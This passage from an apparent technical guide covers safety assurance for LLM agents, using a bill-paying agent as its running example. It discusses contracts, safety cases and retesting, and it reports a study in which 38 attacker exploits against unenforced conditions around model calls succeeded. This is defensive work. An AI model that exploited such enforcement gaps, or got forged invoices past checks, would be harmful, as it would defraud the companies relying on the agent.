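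Now suppose the claim is that the agent never pays a forged invoice. The model might have rejected every forgery in its test, so its contract could be that it rejects any similar forgery. To use this contract, the developers would have to show that the email search returns only similar forgeries. But anyone can send the company an email containing any text, and no program can reliably check whether a new forgery is similar in the ways that affect the model's answer. The developers therefore can't set a useful bound on the model's input, and the argument fails. Even for inputs like those in the test, a sample of the model's answers wouldn't prove that the contract holds.

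Agents often rely on guarantees that nothing enforces. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agents call a language model, and compared the conditions the program needed with those its code enforced. In 82% of cases the program made checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met all the conditions. Language models derived the list of needed conditions and people reviewed it, so these figures depend partly on judgement. The researchers also identified 60 ways an attacker might exploit the gaps in enforcement, and 38 worked when tested. Enforcing the missing condition in code stopped all 38.

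If a proof is out of reach, engineers can combine probabilities instead. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose this for agents with three layers of checks. If each layer meets its guarantee in 99% of cases, the chance that all three do is at least

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97

This holds even if the failures aren't independent. Getting an exact figure requires testing each layer on the cases where the earlier layers met their guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are hard to estimate for language models, because each step depends on the ones before it and the same instructions can produce different plans. The estimates would also need redoing whenever the model changed. Their architecture is a proposal.

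### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) explains that safety cases attach evidence and assumptions to claims of limited scope. Its own scheme does not count evidence from one deployment towards another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of argument, including comparisons with an accepted baseline and arguments that the design restricts what the system can do. A safety case for the bill-paying agent could use both, along with ordinary test results.

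| Claim | Support | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No payment goes to an unapproved account | Contracts for the filter, scaffold and transfer tool | The agent has no other way to move money |
| Fewer than 1% of payments are for the wrong amount | No errors on 300 different invoices, end to end | Future invoices resemble the test invoices |
| The agent makes no more duplicate payments than the clerk did | Results for both on the same invoices | The clerk's record is accurate |
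| The agent rejects forged invoices | Tests on known forgeries only | Criminals won't change their methods |

The last assumption is weak, so the company might have a person approve any invoice with new account details. The table also helps the company see which claims a change would affect. Adding a second payment tool would undermine the first claim, and a supplier's new invoice format would undermine the second.

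Several kinds of evidence for a claim are less reassuring if they share a weakness, for example if the same model produces both the test forgeries and the verdicts.

### An order of work for one deployment

The steps below combine these methods. The sequence as a whole is a proposal, but good evidence supports some of the steps.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Evidence | Hardy and colleagues found that the same results could rank products reliably and models poorly |
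| 2. Test the parts on inputs like those they will receive | Evidence | Yang's rules missed far more dangerous actions in a collection they weren't written for |
| 3. Test the configuration that users will get | Evidence | Some of Claude Code's faults appeared only in the public product |
| 4. Compare the result with the prediction from the parts | Proposal | Predictions can be badly wrong, but that doesn't show that comparing them prevents failures |
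| 5. Investigate any gap | Some evidence | Substitution corrected the designers' priorities in Nushi and colleagues' study, but methods for finding the exact step are still often wrong |
| 6. Retest after each change | Evidence that changes cause failures; proposal on how much to retest | One added instruction made Claude's coding worse |

For the 1,000 legitimate invoices, multiplying the three stage rates gives a predicted correct payment rate of 70.2%, but the agent actually pays 85.5% correctly. With that many runs, the margin of error on the measured rate is about 2 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The log shows that the model corrected 170 wrong invoices and the filter allowed 90% of the resulting payments, which accounts for the 153 extra correct payments.

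The developers should investigate a gap like this even though it is in their favour, because the agent's performance depends on an ability that the stage rates don't measure. Suppose a new model is just as accurate when it receives the right invoice, but corrects only 100 of the 200 wrong ones. The share of invoices paid correctly would fall from 85.5% to 79.2%. A component evaluation that used only correct invoices would miss this drop, but adding deliberately wrong invoices would reveal the problem before release.

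Developers can more easily decide what else to retest if they have recorded which claims depend on which parts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes keeping such records for formal proofs, so that when a payment provider changes its access policy, engineers can trace which contracts the change affects. Test results don't have such exact links. Xu treats regression tests, which repeat earlier cases after a change, as essential for agents. For the bill-paying agent, these tests should cover every failure that the developers have already repaired, and should be run on both the changed part and the whole configuration.
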